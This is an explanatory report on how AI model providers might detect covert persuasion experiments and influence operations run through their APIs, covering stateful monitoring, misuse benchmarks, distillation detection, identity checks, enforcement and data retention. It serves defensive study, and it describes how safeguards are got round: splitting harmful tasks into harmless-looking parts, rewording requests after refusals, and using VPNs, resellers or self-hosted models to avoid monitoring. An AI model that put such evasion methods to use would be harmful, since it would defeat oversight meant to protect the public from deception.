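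Confirmation from the sponsor is harder to fake, as long as the provider finds the contact details independently. A declared campaign should be able to confirm easily, since its name is going on the messages anyway. The client of a firm that poses as ordinary citizens has strong reasons not to answer. Silence wouldn't prove anything, because campaigns are busy and some clients have confidentiality agreements, but a clear yes would be strong evidence that the campaign is a declared one.

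When a customer claims to be doing research, the consent form and debriefing text are more relevant than the ethics approval number. Even a genuine ethics review doesn't mean that participants know about the study, as the Zurich experiment and its false consent claim showed. A customer can also forge an approval letter in minutes, although the provider can check it with the university. A public, dated plan like the one Salvi and colleagues registered before their experiments is also useful because it is hard to backdate. It shows that a study exists, but the provider still has to connect the study to the account.

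A disclosure line such as "paid for by the Committee to Re-elect the Mayor" is the weakest of these when it appears only in the model's output, because the customer can delete it before publication. Operators do edit the output. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news site that was missing the em-dashes in the original output, which left the text garbled. A missing disclosure line is also weak evidence, because mailing software often adds the sponsor's details to every email automatically.

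Checking the published message works better. When a provider finds one prompt's output posted under several unrelated names, as OpenAI did with the Rybar tweets, it has evidence that does not depend on the customer's word. An operator can prevent a match by rewriting the text or, with no extra effort, by sending it privately. A match also leaves the mayor's volunteers under suspicion until someone establishes that they are real people, which the social network is usually better placed to do than the provider.

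### Has anyone built a detector for this?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published classifier or dataset for recognising live persuasion experiments from API usage. Researchers have worked on related problems, mostly by examining texts.

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise persuasive writing. The classifier reads a passage and answers yes or no, and is instructed to answer no when unsure. The benchmark includes human texts and several kinds of AI text, such as paraphrases and rewrites that make the persuasion subtler or more intense. Even a perfect version of this classifier would be little use for finding covert experiments, because it would also flag a flood appeal, a shoe advert or a mayor's speech that deceives no one.

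*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) studies comments from the same Reddit forum as the Zurich experiment. Counting words was a poor way to find persuasive comments because it misses context and how the writers interact. The paper suggests combining psychological theory with language models, and mentions detecting influence campaigns as a possible future use.

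A third approach uses the model's internal activity. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity while the model processes text. They are used to try to predict whether persuasion succeeded, which personality traits are involved, and whether the argument relies on logic, emotion or credibility. This might suit a provider, which can read its own models' internal activity when outsiders can't. A probe could perhaps detect that someone in a conversation is being persuaded. It would not show whether that person had agreed to take part in a study, and it would provide no information about the reader of an email. The experiments used existing conversations and a stand-in model, not live traffic.

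*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) comes closest to covert operations. It compares the vagueness, sentiment and sourcing of articles from a known pro-Russian influence campaign with those of the mainstream press. It also looks for evidence that a language model wrote the campaign articles and tries to identify the class of model. An investigator who already has a suspicious website could use these methods, but a provider knows which model wrote the text and not whether the customer belongs to a campaign.

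The Zurich archive is the closest thing to a public record of a covert experiment, but it contains only the comments the researchers posted. It omits the 15 rejected drafts for each comment, the requests that produced them, and the model and treatment behind each posted comment. Someone training a usage classifier on the archive would learn what the selected comments looked like on Reddit, but not what the researchers' API usage looked like to OpenAI or Anthropic.

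A suitable dataset would need the request histories of many customers, each reliably labeled as covert or honest. Providers hold the histories but can't publish them without exposing their customers, and they know the right label for only a few. Researchers could stage their own experiments with willing participants and release the logs. That would produce good examples of a loop, but the examples of concealment would be only as realistic as the researchers' idea of how a covert operator behaves.

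Some providers have private detectors. Anthropic reports that it built automated detection around the behaviour in several of its influence cases, including the Kenyan and Bangladeshi ones. It has published the websites and social media accounts involved, which help other companies find the same operators. Without false-positive figures, outsiders can't tell whether these detectors recognise covert influence in general or mainly repeat attempts by operators Anthropic has already caught.

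## Can a provider connect requests that look harmless one at a time?

A provider can connect such requests if it keeps some record of them and can tell which ones belong together. Without that record it can't detect a closed loop, because the loop spans several requests and the responses between them. A request for six short posts looks ordinary, and so does a later message reporting how many replies they got.

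Most safety classifiers judge a request alone or with the conversation around it. This works when the text itself is harmful, but much less well when someone splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote difficult biology and hacking questions that leading models refuse to answer. Asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions. When a weaker model broke each question into parts, put the parts to GPT-5 and combined the answers, 51% of the final answers were correct.

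They then tested whether Llama Guard, Meta's free safety classifier, could recognise the parts. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules, but only 0.60 on the divided questions. Extra training on examples of each raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

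Attackers have used the same approach outside the laboratory. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how hackers targeted thirty victims with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by giving it small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

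Most providers allow message testing, so connecting the requests that make up a test usually doesn't reveal a violation, as it would with a hacking attack. A history of requests is therefore most useful if it also brings together scattered signs of concealment, such as invented authors in one request and backup accounts in another.

### Stateful monitoring, step by step

Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with earlier or related requests, not alone. The "state" is whatever the provider has saved about them. A simple version has five steps:

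1. Score each new request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly forbidden).
2. Put it in a group with related requests, such as those from the same account or on the same subject.
3. Save a short record of the request and its score in the group's history.
4. Add up the three highest scores in that history.
5. If the new request passes a high limit on its own, or the sum passes a second limit, send the saved records to a stronger model or a human reviewer. Otherwise, let the request through.

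Suppose the limit is 0.8 for a single request and 1.0 for the sum. The firm posing as neighbours of the flood victims runs three rounds of message testing. The scores are invented.

| Round | Request | Score | Sum of top three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six short posts about blocked drains, in the voices of different residents | 0.3 | 0.3 | Allow |
| 2 | A report that the fourth post got the most replies, and a request for six more like it | 0.3 | 0.6 | Allow |
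| 3 | The best post again, rewritten for ten profiles with invented names and jobs | 0.5 | 1.1 | Escalate |

A classifier that reads one request at a time would pass all three. The reviewer in the third round sees them side by side and can recognise variants, outcome data, a rewrite of the winning variant and a set of made-up authors. This combination is good reason to look further, though the requests don't show who will publish the posts.

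The flood charity's three rounds might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 0.5, and never reach a reviewer. But this depends on the first step treating variants and gift counts as normal. Adding up the scores compounds any consistent error, so if the first step gave each of the charity's requests 0.35, the total would be 1.05 and the provider would be investigating a fundraising appeal.

Using only the three highest scores protects busy customers from false alarms. If the monitor added up every score, a shop that sent 100 requests scoring 0.05 each would reach 5.0 without doing anything suspicious. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built also removes duplicates and requires several earlier records above a minimum score before it escalates a group.

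### Which requests belong together?

The easiest way to connect requests is to group them by account, but an account often combines work for unrelated customers. A marketing agency's account mixes the work of all its clients, and a fundraising tool's account mixes requests from hundreds of charities unless the tool's maker passes along an identifier for each end user. A provider that groups by account could mistake one client's persona requests and another's click counts for parts of a single covert test.

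The alternative is to group by content, which can connect requests from different accounts. The monitor turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares the new request's embedding *e* with the centre *cⱼ* of each group *j* and finds the group with the largest dot product *e · cⱼ*, a measure of similarity. If that dot product is below a set threshold, the request starts a new group. Comparing requests with group centres, instead of with every earlier request, keeps the process fast. Brown and colleagues report almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic.

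Grouping requests by content works better for hacking than for politics. If a town floods, real residents, reporters, the mayor's staff and her opponents may all ask a model for text about drains in the same week. The monitor could put them in one group with the fake-citizen firm, and their moderate scores would add up too. The final reviewer would have to work out which of them were connected.

Message testing gives the provider more time to act than hacking does. A hacker can finish an attack quickly, so Brown and colleagues designed their monitor to act as requests arrive. A customer testing posts has to wait for the public to respond between rounds, so a provider that ran the same check overnight could often step in before the next round. But the check would need a history of the whole test, which may take weeks, and the provider would have to be allowed to keep the requests that long.

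### How much does a history help?

In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues simulated harmless and harmful users, each with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. For each user, the monitor saved up to 30 of the prompts that looked most harmful, and a language model read them and labelled the user. Adding this history raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller Llama Guard, even after extra training. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how well the model can reason about the prompts.

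The researchers saved the most suspicious prompts because a record of only the latest ones would lose older evidence as new requests came in. But the false-positive rate still rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's requests. An agency with one covert client among fifty would present this problem. The researchers also assumed that the provider could trace each request to a single user.

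The May 2026 monitor does not rely on that assumption. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had one model direct a hacking task while other models, each in a fresh conversation, did small pieces of it without seeing the goal. They hid 50 such attacks in ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic and repeated the test five times with new background samples. They compared a standard monitor, which checked one conversation at a time, with one that also grouped conversations. Both used the same small OpenAI model as judge.

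In the heavier traffic, with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor reached 65.8% recall and the best standard monitor reached 55%, both at a 1.47% false-positive rate. Recall is the share of attack campaigns caught, where a campaign is caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused something. In a stream with 27,200 benign conversations, 1.47% is about 400 conversations.

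With only ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns, compared with 75% for the standard monitor, at false-positive rates of roughly 2% to 3%. Brown and colleagues write that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as background traffic grows very large, but their figures for these two levels show little narrowing. The gap is 6 to 12 points in the lighter traffic and 11 in the heavier. Both monitors missed more campaigns in the heavier traffic, and a large provider has far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

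Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. It also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to break a model's rules tend to reuse variations of the same prompt. During the testing, ambiguous examples stayed in the groups' histories too long and caused false alarms that honest customers would notice. Partly for this reason, the final version removes duplicates and ranks the remaining examples.

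### Reading the whole conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, asked the narrower question of whether a monitor does better with a whole conversation than with one message. Their October benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. For the comparison, they used 1,165 transcripts of tasks divided into smaller requests, half of them harmful. One monitor saw only the agent's current message, while the other saw everything up to that point.

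The cumulative view raised AUC by 0.033 to 0.089 for all nine models that ran both versions. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, AUC rose from 0.909 to 0.961, and recall rose from 81% to 98%. These figures are per transcript, and the recall figures allow the monitor to flag up to 10% of benign transcripts. That would be a very high false-positive rate for a provider with millions of customers.

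The agreement across models is good evidence that context helps, but the size of the gain is less certain. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions. The harmful tasks came from an earlier dataset whose creators had already found the same effect. The benchmark also gives the monitor the right messages in the right order, so it doesn't test the grouping step.

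Using a history made the Gemma monitor's flags less well timed. With the cumulative view, it raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in only 15% of harmful transcripts, compared with 35% for the monitor that saw one message. Most of the mistimed flags came early. Many were on the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which a provider might prefer, but others were on preparation that had not yet harmed anyone. In message testing, the equivalent would be flagging a customer who has asked for some personas but hasn't posted anything.

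The other drawback is that the cumulative monitor often flags transcripts in which the model refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On the nine models where they could set a usable threshold, the monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of these copies. A provider may want to know about a customer who asked for fake neighbours, even if the model refused. But a customer who accepts the refusal and then runs an honest campaign could remain under suspicion for as long as the provider keeps the history.

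### None of this measures persuasion

Research on stateful monitoring mostly concerns hacking, biology and other dangerous tasks, so we don't know how accurately such monitoring would detect live persuasion experiments. The 65.8% figure can't be used as an estimate, because in a hacking test the researchers know which tasks are forbidden, and a model can often recognise them once it sees the pieces together. When testing messages, an honest campaign and a covert one may send exactly the same set of requests.

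The newest work, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), has the same focus. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it works and carries information forward from one word to the next. A trace is the record of an agent's task, and a chunk is part of a trace. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5% of benign traces, while a monitor that read only the text caught 72.7%. They had more than a million labelled chunks to train on, and nobody has published a comparable collection for covert persuasion.

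Labels would also be a problem for a provider measuring its own detector. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, generated artificial user sessions, including coordinated campaigns across several accounts, and trained a detector to sort them into benign and malicious. The detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall when Lee judged it against the true labels, but only 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have. A provider testing a persuasion detector would have only the labels available to its safety team, and even its investigators might disagree about who was posting on whose behalf.

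### The precedent of illicit distillation

The closest existing practice to detecting message tests is detecting customers who collect a model's outputs to train a rival model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and the model being trained is usually the smaller one. AI companies legitimately distill their own models, but distillation is illicit when a competitor collects the answers covertly and without permission.

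A single request in a distillation attack reveals very little, as with message testing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Any business might send that. The pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies.

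The company lists three hallmarks: many requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. It connected the accounts through evidence outside the text, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and other metadata. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before that competitor had released the model it was training, and later checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

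By September the campaigns had grown. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, whose software added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, and it uses classifiers designed to detect this kind of extraction.

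Researchers have tested similar methods on public data. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a window of traffic, meaning a batch of queries from one user or many, with trusted ordinary traffic. It checks whether the batch as a whole has shifted, rather than whether any one query is unusual. Across 14 pairings of attackers and normal queries, the detector flagged almost no benign windows and still detected most attacks.

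Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a monitor could find coordinated accounts from their questions alone. The test added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chat logs. On 17 weeks of data not used to design the monitor, it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that checked each account separately had caught almost none.

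The practical effect of these rates depends on their units. A false alarm in 2% of weeks is about one a year, while refusing something in 1.47% of conversations would affect 14,700 out of every million. The campaigns' 50 accounts also made up an unusually large share of those under observation, at least 14%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined useful recall with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

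Detection weakens when a provider cannot link related accounts. Once the provider has linked some of them, content can still help it find others. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found at least 96% of the full set, although the test used settings that a provider could not know in advance.

### Why the same signs are weaker for message tests

Everything a distiller collects has to pass through the API because it consists of the model's answers, whereas someone testing messages needs the public's responses, which come from inboxes and social networks. Meta's email test reached 5.1 million people and took at least about 120 calls. The Alibaba campaign involved more than a million times as many exchanges as that minimum.

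Repetition is also weaker evidence of a persuasion experiment than of distillation. There are few innocent reasons for hundreds of accounts to send the same reasoning prompt, but a retailer may use one template for every product it sells. Even for distillation, repetition can cause false alarms. Khilar found that harmless groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real extraction did. Marketing agencies that run the same prompts for many clients could similarly set off a persuasion monitor.

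Distillers often need many accounts because Anthropic doesn't sell access to companies in China, and the stolen cards and false identities behind those accounts are themselves evidence of abuse. A domestic marketing firm can pay for one account in its own name and use it to write for 300 fake citizens, whose accounts exist only on the social network. Some influence operators use several accounts with the provider (the Bangladeshi operator had 29), but persuasion testing doesn't require it.

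Operations that persuade through conversation are easier to detect with these methods because every reply passes through a model. Anthropic's September report describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to chat with users as thousands of invented people. The conversations followed a fixed sequence of stages, and the operators' software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The operation sent its requests through many throwaway organisations, most of them tied to proxy networks that Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch. It therefore resembled a distillation campaign in its volume, repetition and coordinated accounts, and users' replies provided outcome data.

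For written posts, a provider would have to look for coordination in customers' requests, but ordinary users' requests can look coordinated too. Khilar argues that a monitor can pick out a campaign only when its accounts look more coordinated than any group of ordinary users active that week. Hundreds of students can ask a model about the same problem before a homework deadline. In the week before an election, thousands of supporters might ask for short posts praising the same candidate, so a covert firm asking for 50 more would be hardest to find when its work mattered most.

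## How do providers watch for abuse, and what do they do when they find it?

Besides the requests themselves, providers may know who opened an account, can look for the posts a customer publishes, and receive tips from other organisations. If the firm that poses as the flood victims' neighbours signs up for API access as a marketing agency, the provider has several chances to notice the firm's message tests, although it designed many of its checks to catch other kinds of abuse.

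### Checking who the customer is

The firm may never have to prove its identity if it only wants short social media posts, because those don't require the newest model. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a customer may need to pass a check before using certain products or models. A business gives its legal name, its address and sometimes a registration number, official documents and a description of how it plans to use OpenAI's services. An individual shows a government ID and may have to take a selfie. Customers who don't pass keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks.

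If the provider does ask customers about their line of business, investigators may later be able to compare the answers with the requests. A company that registered as a garden centre would look suspicious if it asked for the personas of 50 angry residents. But the check can't expose an operator that really is the company it claims to be. The French advertising agency and the Istanbul technology company in Anthropic's cases were working businesses and could probably have passed.

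Identity checks also make it harder for a banned operator to come back. Singh reported in Business Standard that when OpenAI introduced them in 2025, one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation. A similar limit on ordinary Claude accounts would have been a real obstacle to the Bangladeshi operator, who used 29 of them. Location checks are weaker. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the Iranian propaganda staff in its report got in with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location.

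### What the automated checks look for

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, explains how it detects abuse across a customer's requests. A classifier rates the severity of prompts and responses in several categories of harm. Another system looks for patterns across the customer's usage. It gives higher scores when harmful content is frequent or severe, or when the customer's behaviour looks deliberate, as with repeated attempts to jailbreak the model. Microsoft may then sample the suspicious material for review, usually by a language model. An employee may step in if the model's confidence is too low.

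This is a form of stateful monitoring, but it probably wouldn't catch a persuasion experiment, because much of the score depends on how much harmful content the classifier finds. A post complaining about blocked drains isn't harmful, and if one such post scores zero, 300 of them may too.

Other companies' published examples also lean towards harm that is visible in the text. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers its Gemini API, mentions hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's policy also forbids deception, but scanning a text can't establish who will publish it. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels to help keep people from getting hazardous information. It currently ties its blocks on individual users to suspicious biology or chemistry.

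Anthropic's automated checks are more relevant to this problem. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for violations of its election rules, and its threat intelligence team reports that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material all produce signals its systems can detect. That should help detect an operator who does the planning in Claude. But the fake-citizen firm could plan elsewhere and use Claude only to write the posts, which would produce fewer of those signals.

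### Tracing requests to one end user

A customer like the fundraising tool, whose one account serves hundreds of charities, can help OpenAI tell their requests apart by attaching a safety identifier to each one. The identifier is a fixed string of characters that stands for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating it by hashing the person's username or email address, which means running it through a formula that always gives the same result for the same input but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that two requests came from the same person without learning who that person is.

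A user identifier could be very useful for finding a message test. Suppose one user of a fundraising tool asks for six variants on Monday, reports the number of replies on Thursday, and requests ten invented profiles the following week. The identifier connects the three requests and separates them from other charities' work.

Identifiers are optional, however, and the customer supplies them. They work when an honest customer has a dishonest user, but if the fake-citizen firm holds the API account itself, it can send any identifiers it likes or none. The customer's software also has to attach the identifier separately to text requests, image requests and live sessions. If image requests lack it, OpenAI can't use the identifier to connect a persona's posts with its profile picture. Even if every request carries an accurate identifier, it covers only the people using the software, not the people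 who receive the messages.

The customer may be better able to investigate than the provider. If an Azure customer includes a user field in its requests, Microsoft shows the customer an abuse score from 0 to 1 for each end user and how that score has changed. The fundraising tool's maker could check a high score against what it knows about the charity. OpenAI advises customers to require users to register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further.

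### Investigators, public posts and tips

Anthropic's threat intelligence team may see an influence operation while its operators are still building it, whereas a social network usually sees it only after the posts are circulating. But Anthropic can't follow the operation through its API once it goes live, which is also when a message test starts to produce results. From then on, the team's human investigators depend on public material, data from other companies and press reports.

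Public posts can show a message's claimed source, which API logs often can't. Investigators can also use them to link publishers that appear separate. On 11 September 2025, the French agency's fake news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also used the same hosting, which let Anthropic's investigators connect about 70 of them to one operator account.

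Investigators might be able to reconstruct part of the test. If they found six variants posted on X, they could compare the public reply counts and check whether the customer's next request built on the most successful one. A match would be strong evidence of a closed loop, but none of the published influence cases includes one. This method wouldn't work for emails or private messages, which leave no public record.

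Outside tips can supply facts that a provider can't see in API traffic or public posts. A journalist may know who pays for a radio station, and a social network may know that 50 supposed strangers log in from the same place. Tips also help when an operator uses more than one provider. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator, who had repeatedly misused OpenAI's service, led Anthropic to similar misuse on Claude.

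Investigators' logs may still show only a small part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that included a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and that much of what it published seemed to be their own research. If a centre like this tested its messages, the best evidence might be in its staff's notes rather than the provider's logs.

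### From refusal to ban

A provider can respond to suspected abuse without banning anyone. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how Amazon's cloud business handles suspected abuse on Bedrock, a service that runs models from several companies. The table combines AWS's triggers with those of the other companies.

| Response | Stated trigger | Effect on a message test |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model recognises a harmful request | Stops one request |
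| Delayed reply | OpenAI suspects a user and runs extra checks | Holds back one reply, or stops it if the check fails |
| Block on one end user | OpenAI has high confidence that the user broke its policy | Stops one user of the customer's software |
| Warning or enquiry | OpenAI sees repeated high-risk requests; Google, Microsoft or AWS finds a possible or confirmed violation | May leave the test running |
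| Suspension or ban | OpenAI: high-risk requests continue, usually past seven days. Google: serious violations. Microsoft: severe, recurring or uncorrected abuse. AWS: a violation or no reply. Anthropic: an investigation identifies an operation | Stops work through that account |
| Sharing indicators | Anthropic has evidence that could help others act | Helps platforms find the fake accounts |

A refusal is the quickest response, but the customer can try again. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused some requests after identifying one document as material for political defamation. The operators negotiated milder wording and continued building the same capability. A refusal may do little more than show the operator which words to avoid, unless it also alerts an investigator.

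Blocking one end user does less damage to others than blocking a whole organisation. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer suspected of hacking doesn't use safety identifiers, its whole organisation may temporarily lose access to the model. If it does use them, OpenAI may cut off only the suspected user, after human review and warnings. If OpenAI treated influence operations the same way, the fundraising tool would lose one charity instead of hundreds. But under its GPT-5 checks, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so it needs to be confident that it has the right user.

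Warnings suit honest customers because they can explain what they are doing. Microsoft normally gives customers a chance to explain or fix a problem, unless it is severe or recurring. AWS asks customers about their use of the service and may suspend those who don't answer. An agency writing posts for 50 real volunteers, for example, could show who the volunteers are.

A warning gives a covert operator time to finish its work or move elsewhere. OpenAI did not write its seven-day period for message tests, but if it applied the period to a firm that tests a new batch every three days, the firm could complete two more rounds before losing access. Anthropic mentions no warnings in its influence cases. It bans the accounts and, in several cases, the organisation behind them.

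Even after a ban, the 300 fake neighbours remain on the social network and can keep posting text from another source. Providers therefore share indicators, such as web domains, hosting addresses and account names, with companies that can act on them. For the French network, Anthropic shared a sample of the fake news sites and the identifier of the hosting deployment they had in common. A company with access to the right hosting data could use that identifier to look for sites Anthropic had missed.

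### What the companies don't publish

OpenAI gives API customers the most precise account of enforcement, including the error messages, but the detailed rules concern biology, chemistry and hacking. Its August and October 2026 influence reports describe bans on ChatGPT accounts, so they reveal little about how it monitors companies that use the API. Anthropic describes influence operations in detail, including one whose software called Anthropic's API, but it doesn't set out a sequence of thresholds and warnings comparable to OpenAI's.

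When Google finds abuse of its Gemini API, it may email the customer to discuss the problem, then limit or suspend access, and in serious cases close access to other Google services too. Microsoft explains more clearly than Google how separate signs of abuse add up to a suspicious pattern, while AWS gives few details about what its automated systems check for.

None of the five providers publishes the score at which a series of political requests would lead to a review, gives precision or recall figures for detecting covert influence, or describes a check for closed loops. A customer who pastes click counts into a prompt can't tell from the published rules whether doing so affects how closely the provider watches the account.

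### What Anthropic's election tests measure

Anthropic publishes figures on how its models respond to requests for election misuse. Its April 2026 set had 600 single prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and an appropriate response meant refusing the harmful ones and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600.

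The models did worse when the misuse developed over several messages. Anthropic simulated conversations in which someone worked step by step towards an influence operation, using tactics such as fake personas and deceptive amplification. Sonnet responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 94%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations, so it's hard to know whether the gap between the models is meaningful. The drop from the single-prompt scores is more informative, because a real operator is more likely to approach the task gradually than to ask outright for election misinformation.

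A real operator can also try more than once. If each attempt had Opus's 6% chance of an inappropriate response, independent of the others, the chance of at least one such response in ten attempts would be 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). With Sonnet's 10%, it would be 65%. These figures are only rough illustrations, because real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse a similar one.

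These tests measure what a model agrees to do, and Anthropic's test of autonomous campaigns also measured what models can do when run without safeguards. None of the tests measures whether monitoring finds a customer who misuses a model. A model could score perfectly on the 600 prompts while its provider missed every covert message test, because "creating campaign content" counts as legitimate. The fake-citizen firm could ask for that content in the same words as a declared campaign, and writing it would be an appropriate answer. A detection test would have to hide covert customers among honest ones and count how many the investigators found.

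Anthropic says its deployed models also have extra monitoring and a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. However, the political neutrality instructions it describes apply to Claude.ai, its own chat service. A customer's software can reach the model through the API without going through Claude.ai, so those instructions may not cover API use.

### When another company runs the model

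Companies that make models monitor the customers they serve directly, but many customers instead use a cloud host, which runs the model on its own computers. Microsoft doesn't make Azure customers' prompts and responses available to OpenAI, even when they use OpenAI's models. If a social network sent OpenAI a list of fake accounts whose posts came from an Azure customer, OpenAI would have no record of the requests that produced those posts. Microsoft might have a record, but someone would have to know to ask Microsoft for it.

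A model's maker may see more customer traffic from one cloud than from another. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, AWS customers could use them only if they agreed to share their prompts and the models' responses with Anthropic, according to Securosis, a security research firm. By October, AWS was keeping Fable 5 traffic itself and not sharing it with Anthropic. In November, Google Cloud still required customers of both models to allow sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic's investigators could therefore have a Fable 5 customer's history from Google Cloud but not from AWS.

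Cloud hosts also monitor some models more closely than others. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for the Claude Fable and Mythos models and several families of GPT models, unless a customer has an approved exemption. For most of its own Gemini models, it may log prompts only after a classifier flags suspicious activity, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this by default. Monitoring some models more closely makes sense for hacking, where a more capable model can do more damage, but less sense for persuasion experiments, because an ordinary model can write adequate posts. A series of harmless-looking requests to such a model might never trigger the logging that would let an investigator connect them.

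Some intermediaries help providers distinguish end users they don't deal with directly. Vercel's gateway, which sends customers' requests to different companies' models, lets customers attach a safety identifier for this purpose.

Grey-market resellers have good reason not to do this. In July 2026, Okta, an identity-management company, investigated one called Poison Claude. Its operators pooled accounts that came with free Amazon credit and routed each customer's requests through one of them, so the account holder Amazon saw was not the person sending the prompts. Customers paid 5% to 15% of the official price, in cryptocurrency. A page the operators had left exposed showed 872 active users.

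In a message test run through a pool like this, the variants could go through one account and the outcome data through another, both mixed with strangers' coding questions. Checking the account holder's ID wouldn't reveal the operator. The provider would have to connect the requests by their content, which is much harder with marketing copy than with instructions for a cyberattack. The reseller can read every prompt, but reporting suspicious customers would draw attention to its own business.

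Sometimes a provider monitors the wrong customer or receives no traffic to monitor. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who used one API key stolen from a customer for about three weeks. It also describes a fraudulent reseller that secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Someone running a message test through that service might believe they were using Claude while Anthropic received none of their requests.

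None of these checks covers an operator who runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Even when OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models run on Amazon's computers, AWS excludes them from the abuse-detection storage it applies to OpenAI's other models. Social networks and outside researchers can still find the posts, but they don't have the drafts and reported results that an API log might contain.

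A provider may still find such an operator through a smaller task. In its August 2026 case, OpenAI began with AI-generated social media posts and followed them to the International Burke Institute's website. OpenAI's models had not written the articles there, but the operators had used ChatGPT to promote them.

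## How much of a customer's usage may a provider inspect?

A social network that discovers the 300 fake neighbours can send their posts to the model provider, but the provider may be unable to trace them to a customer if it has already deleted the requests that produced them. How long the provider keeps those requests depends on its terms, the model the customer used and privacy law. Some customers have arranged for it to keep none.

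### What a provider can hold

Prompts and responses are the most revealing records because they show the variants, any reply counts the customer pastes in and any invented authors. A provider may also keep results derived from this text, such as a classifier's score for each request. A score is less sensitive than the text, but it records only what the classifier was built to detect. If the classifier rated a post about blocked drains as harmless, the score would not show that the customer wanted the post written under a false name.

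Account and billing data show who pays, while usage statistics show when and how many requests arrived. In its terms for API data, OpenAI calls such records "system data" and separates them from customer content. Its list of system data also includes structured output schemas, the templates customers use to get a model's replies in fixed fields. A template with fields named "persona", "variant" and "replies last week" would describe a message test without containing any posts. However, the list comes from OpenAI's rules on where it stores data, which don't cover how long it keeps schemas or whether investigators look at them.

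### OpenAI's rules

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. An investigator who opens a case before the logs are deleted can therefore probably save the evidence.

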